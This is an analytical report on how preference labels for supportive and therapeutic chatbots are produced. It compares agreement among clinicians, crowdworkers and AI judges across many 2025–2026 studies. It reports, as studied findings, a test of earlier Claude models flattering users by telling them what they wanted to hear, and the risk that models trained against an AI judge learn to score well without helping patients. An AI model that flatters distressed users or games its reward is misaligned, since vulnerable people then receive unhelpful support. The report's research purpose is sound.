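# Whose expert judgment should supply preference labels on supportive and therapeutic AI behaviour

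## How preference labels train a supportive AI, and who supplies them now

AI chatbots learn how to answer people in distress partly from preference labels, which are recorded judgments that one response to a message is better than another. Developers collect thousands of these labels and adjust a language model until it produces more responses of the preferred kind. They often collect more labels to test the result. The people who supply these judgments, called raters, may be clinicians (professionals qualified to treat mental health problems), trained coders who have learned to apply a specific written scoring scheme, or lay raters with no clinical training, usually online crowdworkers paid by the task. In many recent projects, the rater is an AI judge, a second language model instructed to score or compare responses.

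This training now affects many people. Almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share has held, roughly 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

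### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone tells an AI that they have stopped answering their friends' calls. In response A, the AI says this sounds exhausting and asks what goes through their mind when the phone rings. In response B, it suggests sending one friend a short text tonight. A rater picks A. The label records the message, both responses and the rater's choice, but usually not the reason for it.

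No developer can put a rater in front of every response a chatbot will ever write, so the usual next step is a reward model: a model that learns from the labels to give any response a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

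r_a and r_b are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training applies the formula in reverse, because the developer knows the raters' choices and needs the scores. Suppose the rater chose A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. The model then gives the rater's choice only a 27% chance. This counts as a large error, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. After thousands of pairs, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen. When raters contradict one another, the gaps between scores shrink towards zero.

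The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. This is a problem for supportive AI because no score on the scale means that a response helps. A response gets a high score when labellers prefer it to others, and they still pick one when both responses are harmful.

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. In one common method, the chatbot writes several responses to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

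Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference and adjusts the working model so that, compared with the copy, it becomes more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry formula is still there underneath. In place of r, DPO uses

β × log(probability under the working model / probability under the frozen copy)

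where β is a constant that the developer sets. With β at 0.1, a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios makes a gap of 1, and so the same 73%. If the raters liked warmth, or length, or sound clinical judgment, either route will amplify it, and neither has any independent way to find out which of those things did the distressed person any good.

### Agreement between raters, and being right

Reliability is how consistently different raters, or repeated ratings, agree about the same response. Validity is how well a label measures what it is meant to measure, which here is whether the response helps the person. Five raters who always choose the longer reply would be perfectly reliable, but their labels would be useless if length has nothing to do with recovery. Labels that are valid but unreliable are rare, because labels that contradict each other at random cannot measure anything well.

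The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters reach the same verdict. It can overstate reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two clinicians who each approve 90% of responses might agree 85% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time if each approved 90% at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is 0.03 divided by 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

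Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead: it is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses rated rather than from raters and error. An ICC of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variance reflects real differences between the responses. All four statistics measure reliability, and raters who make the same mistakes can still score high on any of them.

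### Clinicians at OpenAI, and what other companies do

OpenAI keeps a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. For the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, more than 170 of them (psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners) did one or more of the following: wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models, and gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe kinds of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired behaviour in each. It had outside experts review its definitions.

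The results of those jobs are used at different stages. A model can learn to imitate an ideal response, while ratings can be used to compare two models, or the ratings of two responses can be compared to produce a preference label. The announcement gives no breakdown of how many of the clinicians' ratings were used for training and how many only for testing.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and found fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Undesired responses fell by 39% for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 52% for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI's automated graders, which checked responses against the taxonomies, found that compliance in psychosis and mania conversations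 rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the new one. The two results are not directly comparable because the clinicians used GPT-4o as the baseline.

All of these figures are based on ratings of responses, and a response succeeds if a clinician or an automated grader finds it desirable. OpenAI did not report whether users called a helpline or felt better a month later. This is a significant omission, but it is normal in the field.

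The company's 2026 work measures success the same way. In OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when ChatGPT should keep a short note about earlier signs of danger and how long the note should stay relevant. The model succeeded if it gave the intended safe response in test conversations, and its performance improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after working with more than 80 licensed experts, extends the testing from emergencies to ordinary troubles such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress.

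Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a different mixture in December 2025. Its reward for appropriate answers combines feedback from "real people" with data the company generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, and in-house experts help decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations. Anthropic did not describe the people who gave the feedback, but one of its own tests suggests that their identity could matter. Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been telling the user what they wanted to hear, and counted how often the newer model changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which in testing could feel excessive to the user, and said it had reduced that tendency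 in Opus. A user who found the pushback grating and a clinician worried about a delusion might well label the same pair of responses in opposite ways.

Smaller companies say they involve clinicians more directly in training the model. Slingshot, which makes a therapy app called Ash, announced in July 2025 that its clinical team fine-tunes the model to teach it, among other things, when to challenge someone and when to stay silent. Slingshot then trains the model with reinforcement learning.

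### Language models as raters

A language model, GPT-4o, supplies the preference labels for ChatThero, a system for people recovering from addiction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) created simulated patients from anonymised Reddit posts and gave each one a history, a memory and a level of resistance to treatment. A therapy model drafts several replies to the patient, using 18 techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that brings out a person's own reasons to change, and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. GPT-4o ranks the drafts for empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness. The rankings are turned into preference pairs, which are used to train the therapy model through direct preference optimisation (DPO). When treatment spans several sessions, GPT-4o also assesses whether a reply correctly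 uses earlier visits and responds to whatever has gone wrong since.

Wang and colleagues report outcomes for patients simulated by language models. Motivation rose from 2.39 to 4.10 on a five-point scale, and confidence from 1.52 to 3.19. GPT-4o rates the patients' motivation from the dialogue, and it also wrote the patient profiles and the first training dialogues. A system that learns to produce dialogue GPT-4o rates highly should do well on this test whether or not it would help anyone stop using drugs.

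Two licensed physicians rated dialogues without knowing which model had produced them, and Wang and colleagues found that the physicians' ratings were in line with the AI judge's. This agreement is useful, but it checks one set of labels against another. The scale also left little room for differences, with ChatThero scoring 4.93 out of 5 for empathy and plain GPT-4o scoring 4.87. Wang and colleagues call for future rewards tied to abstinence and to whether people stick to their care plans, both of which happen outside the conversation.

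*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) ties its AI judge more closely to clinicians. Two licensed CBT practitioners scored simulated sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess therapists on 11 skills, each marked from 0 to 6. They also flagged four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to address a crisis. A language model then did the same scoring, and its rank correlation with the practitioners averaged 0.56. The model's scores supply the reward directly, without preference pairs. A session's reward is the sum of its skill scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for each safety failure.

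Each safety failure subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so missing a crisis lowers it as much as losing 0.6 of a point on a single skill. Unsafe behaviour still fell, from 0.38 to 0.20 by human judgment. The reward includes nine skills and omits two that the practitioners did not score reliably enough. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.35 for the use of CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery, the skill of leading clients to their own conclusions through questions, compared with 0.72 for pacing. A model can therefore train as a CBT therapist without earning direct credit for guided discovery, which many would call central to CBT, because two experts could not agree on how well a therapist had done it.

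Human ratings of skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on the rescaled range after training. The patients in every session were simulated, so this is a gain in technique and doesn't show whether real patients would benefit.

Huang and colleagues chose a checklist because they think pairwise labels are hard to interpret and cover little of clinical skill. One of their examples of the pairwise approach is PsychoCounsel, a 2025 preference dataset. Its builders tried to put some clinical content into the pairs. They scored responses on written counselling principles, turned the scores into synthetic preferences, and had two psychotherapists check 200 of the pairs.

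Other 2026 projects divide the work between people and models differently. *PSY-STEP* (2026) uses a simulated evaluator to pick the preferred output from ten candidates, and three people check its choices on a sample of 100 cases. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) takes its 3,667 pairs from simulated counselling and selects responses from three standpoints: the client's (how supportive a response feels), the counsellor's (whether it is sound therapy) and a judge's (whether it addresses the core problem). The use of three separate standpoints suggests that they sometimes lead to different choices.

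*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that again uses human choices, but only at the start of training. Several language models responded at the same points in real support conversations. Three annotators voted on each anonymous pair of responses, and the majority votes produced 2,800 labels. These labels train a model to write a marking scheme for each turn of a conversation. The scheme sets how much weight to give to understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings, and helping them move forward. The model is rewarded when the responses that annotators preferred score higher under its scheme than the ones they rejected. An AI judge then applies the schemes to train the chatbot, without any further human choices.

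On an empathy benchmark called EMPA, CARE raised the best previous score from 28.11 to 83.54 with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, and from 25.42 to 38.44 with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The score rose with both AI judges, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge, at about 55 points with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 13 with GPT-5.5.

### Votes, crowdworkers and peers

Online support forums contain many free judgments of supportive replies. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used them in *LLUMI* to build a writing assistant for people who reply to others on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. They started with more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments, and took the top 2% of comments by score as preferred responses and the bottom 15% as rejected ones. The two comments in each preference pair had to differ by at least 15 points. They added pairs with a well-liked human comment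 as the preferred response and the model's own early attempt as the rejected one. This gave 4,390 preference pairs for a first round of DPO.

The second round used crowdworkers, who rated 840 responses for readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. The response with the higher average became the preferred one, which made 675 new pairs. The crowdworkers gave the Reddit comments a mean of 2.93 for empathy, against 4.36 for the model after its first round, and 3.15 for safety, against 4.47. So human comments, which were always preferred to the model's own drafts in the first round, must mostly have been rejected in the second. The comments the crowdworkers saw may not have been the most upvoted ones, so this is not a clean comparison of forum members' judgment with crowdworkers'. Still, the two groups seem to have pushed the model in different directions.

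Crowdworkers also did the final evaluation, using the same five questions on a separate set of posts, and they put the model within about 1% of GPT-5-nano. The model's average response had by then grown from 239 words to 331.

Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, also tried using downvoted Reddit comments as examples of bad support, but dropped them as unreliable because the votes often reflected engagement more than relevance. This finding directly challenges half of LLUMI's method. In their alternative, GPT-4.1 summarises peers' comments on each of 4,455 posts, and the summary becomes the preferred response. GPT-4.1 then writes a deliberately poor response based on a list of 11 kinds of bad support, such as invalidating someone's feelings or cheering them up at the wrong moment. No rater has to compare the two responses, because the pair is built so that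 the label is correct, provided that the peers gave good advice.

After training, a larger share of the models' suggestions matched what peers had recommended on similar posts. For Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the share rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Chandra and colleagues call this a proxy for the quality of support, not a direct measure. They also found that, as a side effect, the trained models leaned heavily towards practical problem-solving and away from helping people soothe distress. Yet about 71% of the training posts were labelled for emotion-focused coping, and only 37% for problem-focused coping. Peers may simply like giving practical advice. A match with their comments cannot show whether that advice helped the people who wrote the posts.

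### A trial that measured symptoms

At least one chatbot has a different kind of evidence behind it, from outcomes measured later in the people it helped. Therabot, from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to have clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The trial was randomised, and participants' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved significantly, according to the summary in Huang and colleagues' *TherapyGym*.

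A trial like this tests a whole chatbot. Each participant reads many responses but reports symptoms only occasionally, so the results cannot show which responses helped or harmed. A labeller has to compare individual responses from the text alone, before their effects are known. The person who stopped answering the phone might do better with the question about the calls or with the nudge to send a text, and it is unclear who, if anyone, can predict which will help.

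## How far clinicians agree when they rate the same AI responses

When clinicians rate the same AI responses, their agreement ranges from barely better than chance to fairly good across the several groups researchers have studied. If clinicians could tell how a response would affect someone by reading it, they would usually give it similar scores. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, but when one clinician calls a response best practice and another calls it dangerous, at least one of them is a poor guide to how it will affect the person reading it.

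### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, varying how ill the imagined user was and how plainly the user described the problem. For example, one heavy drinker hints at an "elaborate" after-work routine, while another admits to drinking far more than before. Each message also created a risk that the model would respond in a particular harmful way, such as encouraging self-harm, going along with a delusion, or scolding someone for behaviour that comes from ADHD.

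The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. Two covered safety, namely how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. The other six covered quality, including empathy, active listening and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the AI explains its limits and when to see a professional. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored the responses alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

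The table gives the reliability of one psychiatrist's score taken alone (the single-rater ICC), Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
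| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow a convention in which an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair and 0.75 or more is excellent. Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC across all eight factors was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC for most factors into the fair range, but for the boundaries factor it is still no higher than 0.22.

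The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous conversations. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.602 points on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 on suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, because the rules for handling suicide are clearer than those for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, based on 36 responses per topic. If nearly all the ADHD responses were good, the psychiatrists also had less room to disagree about them.

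### Three ways of judging a response

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three evaluative frameworks, or sets of priorities for judging responses.

Psychiatrist A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and generally passed a response that did no harm, even if it did little good. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe response as a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another, and an AI has no information about how isolated its user is or what care they can get.

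For the person in the previous section who has stopped answering their friends' calls, neither the question about the phone nor the suggestion of a short text is likely to hurt anyone, so A would presumably pass both. B would compare them on which one keeps the person talking. C might mark both down for not disclosing that they come from a machine.

On the boundaries factor, C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C told the interviewer that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, and was surprised at how few did. A thought it was enough if a response suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy.

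Jafari and colleagues conclude that this disagreement comes from principle rather than error. They argue that more discussion would not remove it, because someone would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that an average of the three views would match nobody's.

### Principle, wording or noise

The interviews reveal a difference in values, but it is much less clear that this difference explains the numbers, as the boundaries case illustrates.

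The psychiatrists' scale defined level 2 for boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while the description of level 4 began with a "clear role statement". A response that never mentions being an AI should therefore not get a 4, even if it sensibly recommends a doctor. C may have followed this wording more closely than A did. The scale also had no level for a response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't diagnose anyone, which probably describes many responses, so the psychiatrists had to improvise. Three yes-or-no questions would have avoided this: whether the response disclosed that it came from an AI, whether it recommended professional care, and whether it offered a diagnosis. A and C would probably have agreed on most of the answers while still differing over how much an AI disclaimer matters.

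Jafari and colleagues describe C as the psychiatrist who found the responses most harmful, based on C's high harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78. But on their scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so the scores as printed make C the psychiatrist who found the responses safest. A psychiatrist can consistently judge a response harmless and also inadequate, but that is a different outlook from the one the researchers attribute to C.

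Measured agreement also depends on the statistic. Both the ICC used here and alpha count a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. If two raters give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2, they never rank two responses in opposite orders, yet their alpha is −0.5. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly above zero, and this kind of ICC is positive only if the raters' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together. A large difference in strictness combined with weak agreement about which responses are better would produce both numbers.

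Strictness would matter much less in preference labels, because a psychiatrist who scores every response one point lower than a colleague would still pick the same winner from each pair. Some of the disagreement in this study would have disappeared if the psychiatrists had chosen between responses, but how much is unknown. C's scores for boundaries barely varied, so most of C's choices on that factor would have been ties. The researchers have released the ratings, so anyone could recalculate agreement after adjusting for each psychiatrist's strictness.

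An ICC can also be low because the responses differ little in quality. Suppose the true quality of a set of responses has a variance of 0.1 and the raters add noise with a variance of 0.3. The ICC is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. If the same raters, with the same noise, score a more varied set with a true variance of 0.9, the ICC rises to 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. All four models here came from major developers, and most of the average scores lie between 3.5 and 4.8, so the psychiatrists may have been rating responses of similar quality.

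We also don't know how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody rated the same response twice. Inconsistency of this kind can be a large source of error. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

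The interviews can't establish whether the psychiatrists' frameworks caused their disagreement either. Each framework was represented by only one psychiatrist, so its influence can't be separated from that person's habits, and people asked to explain their scores afterwards usually find a coherent story. Some of the disagreement the psychiatrists described came from missing information. They saw a single message and a single response, with no history, and B pointed out that each rater had to picture the patient: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two clinicians with identical principles would disagree if one pictured a lonely teenager and the other a middle-aged man with a therapist.

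The study is good evidence that these three psychiatrists, after 90 minutes of preparation, were not interchangeable on these scales. It does not show that they would still have disagreed with a better scale or longer training. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

### What 74% agreement is worth

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on a simpler question, whether a response was desirable or undesirable. Two people answering it by coin toss would agree half the time, so the clinicians' agreement is weaker than it first looks.

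How good 74% is depends on how many of the responses were desirable. If half were, Cohen's kappa is 0.48. If 80% were, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.19. The same sum for other values, assuming that both clinicians approve the same share of responses, gives this:

| Share of responses judged desirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
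|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

OpenAI did not publish the share, or a kappa. It described the agreement as "fair" without naming a scale. On the scale that Jafari and colleagues use, 74% agreement would count as fair only if no more than about two-thirds of the responses fell on the same side. That may well have been so, since OpenAI tests on difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to draw out undesired responses. The true kappa is probably nearer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Even then, OpenAI's clinicians would agree far too little for one to stand in for another.

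Agreement beyond chance can be calculated for HealthBench, OpenAI's large test of medical responses. Physicians judged whether a response met a written criterion, yes or no, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the judgments were "yes", physicians would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, works out at roughly 0.36. OpenAI reported a lower range for agreement between physicians, 55 to 75%, apparently using a measure that gives more weight to the rarer verdict.

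Clinicians also disagree when they diagnose patients in person. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28.

### Experienced counsellors and a medication question

A Japanese panel with many more raters showed similarly low single-rater reliability. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, gave 15 counselling experts 18 complete sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience. The panel, which had no joint training, scored each session for empathy, partnership, overall quality and two motivational interviewing skills. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales.

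Agreement on the fifth scale, "softening sustain talk", was 0.03. This scale rates how well the counsellor responds when a client argues for staying as they are. The experts complained that the simulated clients showed little resistance, so the counsellor seldom had any sustain talk to soften. This is a clear example of raters failing to agree because they had almost nothing to rate.

Averaging helped a great deal. Kiuchi and colleagues report ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged scores on the four better scales, though these figures need some care. The usual formula for the reliability of an average is

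k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the single-rater ICC and k is the number of raters. With r between 0.20 and 0.26, it gives 0.79 to 0.84 when k is 15, the size of the whole panel. Only eight to ten experts rated any one session. With nine, the reliability is about 0.69 to 0.76, which is still respectable. The averages also picked up a real difference between counsellors: sessions in which the AI had only a minimal instruction scored 0.8 to 1.1 points lower, on those four scales, than sessions in which the same model followed a structured procedure. Individually the experts were noisy, but they were not responding to nothing. What an average can and cannot repair is a matter for a later section.

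Clinicians can disagree even about answers to questions of medical fact. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) showed ten psychiatrists two answers to each of 38 questions about escitalopram, a common antidepressant. One answer came from ChatGPT and the other from a model built on patient leaflets and similar material. The psychiatrists rated both for accuracy, completeness and safety, then chose the one they preferred. Their agreement was slight, with a Kendall's W of 0.110 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

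Of the evidence here, the choices in this study most closely resemble real preference labels. Overall, the psychiatrists chose ChatGPT 57.6% of the time. The four who had been certified for less than five years chose it 71.7% of the time, the four in mid-career 49.3%, and the two most experienced 46.1%. With so few people, these differences could easily reflect personal taste rather than career stage. A more informative result is that the psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT overall even though they judged its answers complete only 56.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the other model. ChatGPT's answers were about half as long and more often rated accurate. A clinician making a single choice has to weigh these qualities against one another, and the label does not record how.

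### Clinicians who do agree

The best-documented case of high agreement comes from the testing of VERA-MH, a safety test for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six licensed clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. This seems surprisingly high compared with the figures from Jafari and colleagues, since suicide was one of the topics on which their psychiatrists disagreed most.

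The clinicians had a different task, however, which was to fill in a 30-item form. Most items covered specific things the chatbot did or failed to do, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts or giving a crisis line. Fixed rules then turned the items into ratings on five dimensions, with the worst failure deciding each rating. Bentley and colleagues had also decided in advance how to rate a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI, the issue that divided psychiatrists A and C. Such a chatbot gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so clinicians should tick the same box whether they think the reminder is essential or pointless.

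Training and feedback probably helped the clinicians agree. They practised beforehand, and after every 30 conversations the researchers checked agreement and gave them general feedback. All six worked for the same company, Spring Health, and may have shared its habits in handling risk, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the result. The conversations also varied enough to give the raters real differences to find, with 31% of the ratings best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% high potential for harm.

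All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of cases, but some of their disagreements were serious. When two clinicians differed, the most common split, at 27.5% of disagreements, was between best practice and high potential for harm, the two ends of the scale. The scoring rules partly explain this, because one clinician ticking one extra box can move a rating from top to bottom. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rated each conversation. The psychologist was the odd one out in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so the disagreements did not follow professional lines.

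*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) also used a long list of specific items, covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 simulated conversations and agreed on 89.4% of item comparisons about the chatbot's conduct. They agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe the user's suicide risk was, which also affects whether a response is good.

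The 89.4% is raw agreement, so it needs the same caution as OpenAI's figure. Clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on the clinical judgement items, but the 125 model set-ups that Vowels and colleagues later tested averaged 99.8 out of 100 on that dimension. If the rated conversations were similarly good, two clinicians would have agreed about as often by marking every item "pass" without reading. Agreement fell to 82.1% on whether the chatbot had properly explored the risk, where models differed more.

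Clinicians can agree closely without joint training. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals who together held 32 kinds of licence or degree. They worked separately through an online questionnaire, with no joint training, and used broad five-point scales similar to those Jafari and colleagues used. Alpha was 0.82 for overall quality, 0.83 for empathy and 0.72 for toxicity, the lowest value across the five scales.

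The material was different. Five professionals rated each set of four answers to a real person's question, three written by language models and one by a therapist on an online forum. The answers were far apart in quality. Llama 3.3 averaged 4.29 out of 5 overall, GPT-4 and Gemini about 3.3, and the online therapists 2.60. The alphas are means over questions, so they seem to reflect how well five people agreed about four rather different answers to one person's problem. That is much easier than placing 360 fairly similar responses to many different people on a single scale. Expert annotators for *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which generates synthetic counselling sessions, also compared material side by side. They ranked sessions from different datasets, and their alpha was about 0.70 on most qualities.

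### What separates high from low agreement

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so any comparison must draw on studies that used different raters and statistics.

| Study | What clinicians judged | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single responses, eight 5-point scales | 90 minutes together | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Whole sessions, five 5-point scales | No joint training | ICC 0.03–0.26 |
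| Hish and colleagues | Pairs of medication answers | None described | W 0.11 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Written criteria, met or not | Not part of the analysis | Kappa about 0.36 |
| OpenAI | Desirable or undesirable | Not published | 71–77% raw |
| Bentley and colleagues | 30 specific items, fixed scoring rules | Training and regular feedback | Alpha 0.77 |
| Vowels and colleagues | Specific items on conduct | Shared rubric | 89% raw |
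| Li and colleagues | Four answers to one question | Questionnaire only | Alpha 0.72–0.83 |

The difference between safety and quality questions does not explain the pattern of agreement. Safety ratings were among the least reliable in Jafari and colleagues' study but among the most reliable in Bentley and colleagues' study, which dealt with suicide throughout. Clinical experience does not explain the pattern either, since the Japanese panel had plenty of it.

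Breaking a broad question into specific ones seems to help clinicians agree, particularly when they are judging whether something happened. The two practitioners in *TherapyGym* agreed far more about pacing than about guided discovery, which takes more interpretation. But agreement can be low even with a checklist. In HealthBench, physicians used written criteria with only two possible answers, and their kappa was about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that about 70% of those criteria called for a value judgment about what a response ought to do. Criteria with more value-judgment language produced slightly more disagreement.

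HealthBench also provides the best evidence on whether some doctors are simply harsher than others, and mostly they are not. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. This looks very different from the large, consistent gap between psychiatrists A and C. HealthBench covers general medicine, where views about the proper role of an AI may matter less, and its yes-or-no verdicts leave less room for differences in strictness to show.

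Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations as lacking context or unclearly worded, and others as cases where medicine has no settled answer. Disagreement was 28.0% where something was missing or unclear. It was 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Doctors can apparently agree that a response handles a hard question well, but they have more trouble when each has to guess who is asking, as psychiatrist B described. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying more context would help but would leave most of the disagreement in place.

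The effect of training is harder to assess, because Bentley and colleagues got high agreement from clinicians they had trained, but Li and colleagues got it without training. Ninety minutes of training is also short by the standards of the field. Kiuchi and colleagues note that coders learning the standard scoring system for motivational interviewing have had around 40 hours of instruction and practice, and that even then agreement on some of its scales was only fair. Training may help most when the responses are similar and raters have to notice small differences.

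The variety of the responses probably affects agreement more than any of these factors. Clinicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that they split over the ones in between. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because clinicians who all pass a response have by definition agreed about it. The split is a problem for collecting preference labels because developers often take both responses in a pair from the same model, which makes them more alike than an answer from Llama and one from a therapist on a forum. For such pairs, the alphas of 0.8 from Li and colleagues probably overstate how far clinicians would agree, and the near-even choices of the psychiatrists in Hish and colleagues' study may be a better guide.

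Developers can avoid this disagreement by writing the contested decisions into the scoring rules, as Bentley and colleagues did. The clinicians then agree about whether a response follows the rules, but their agreement is not evidence that the rules are right. Checking responses against the rules also may not require a clinician.

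## How crowdworkers, trained coders and AI judges compare with experts

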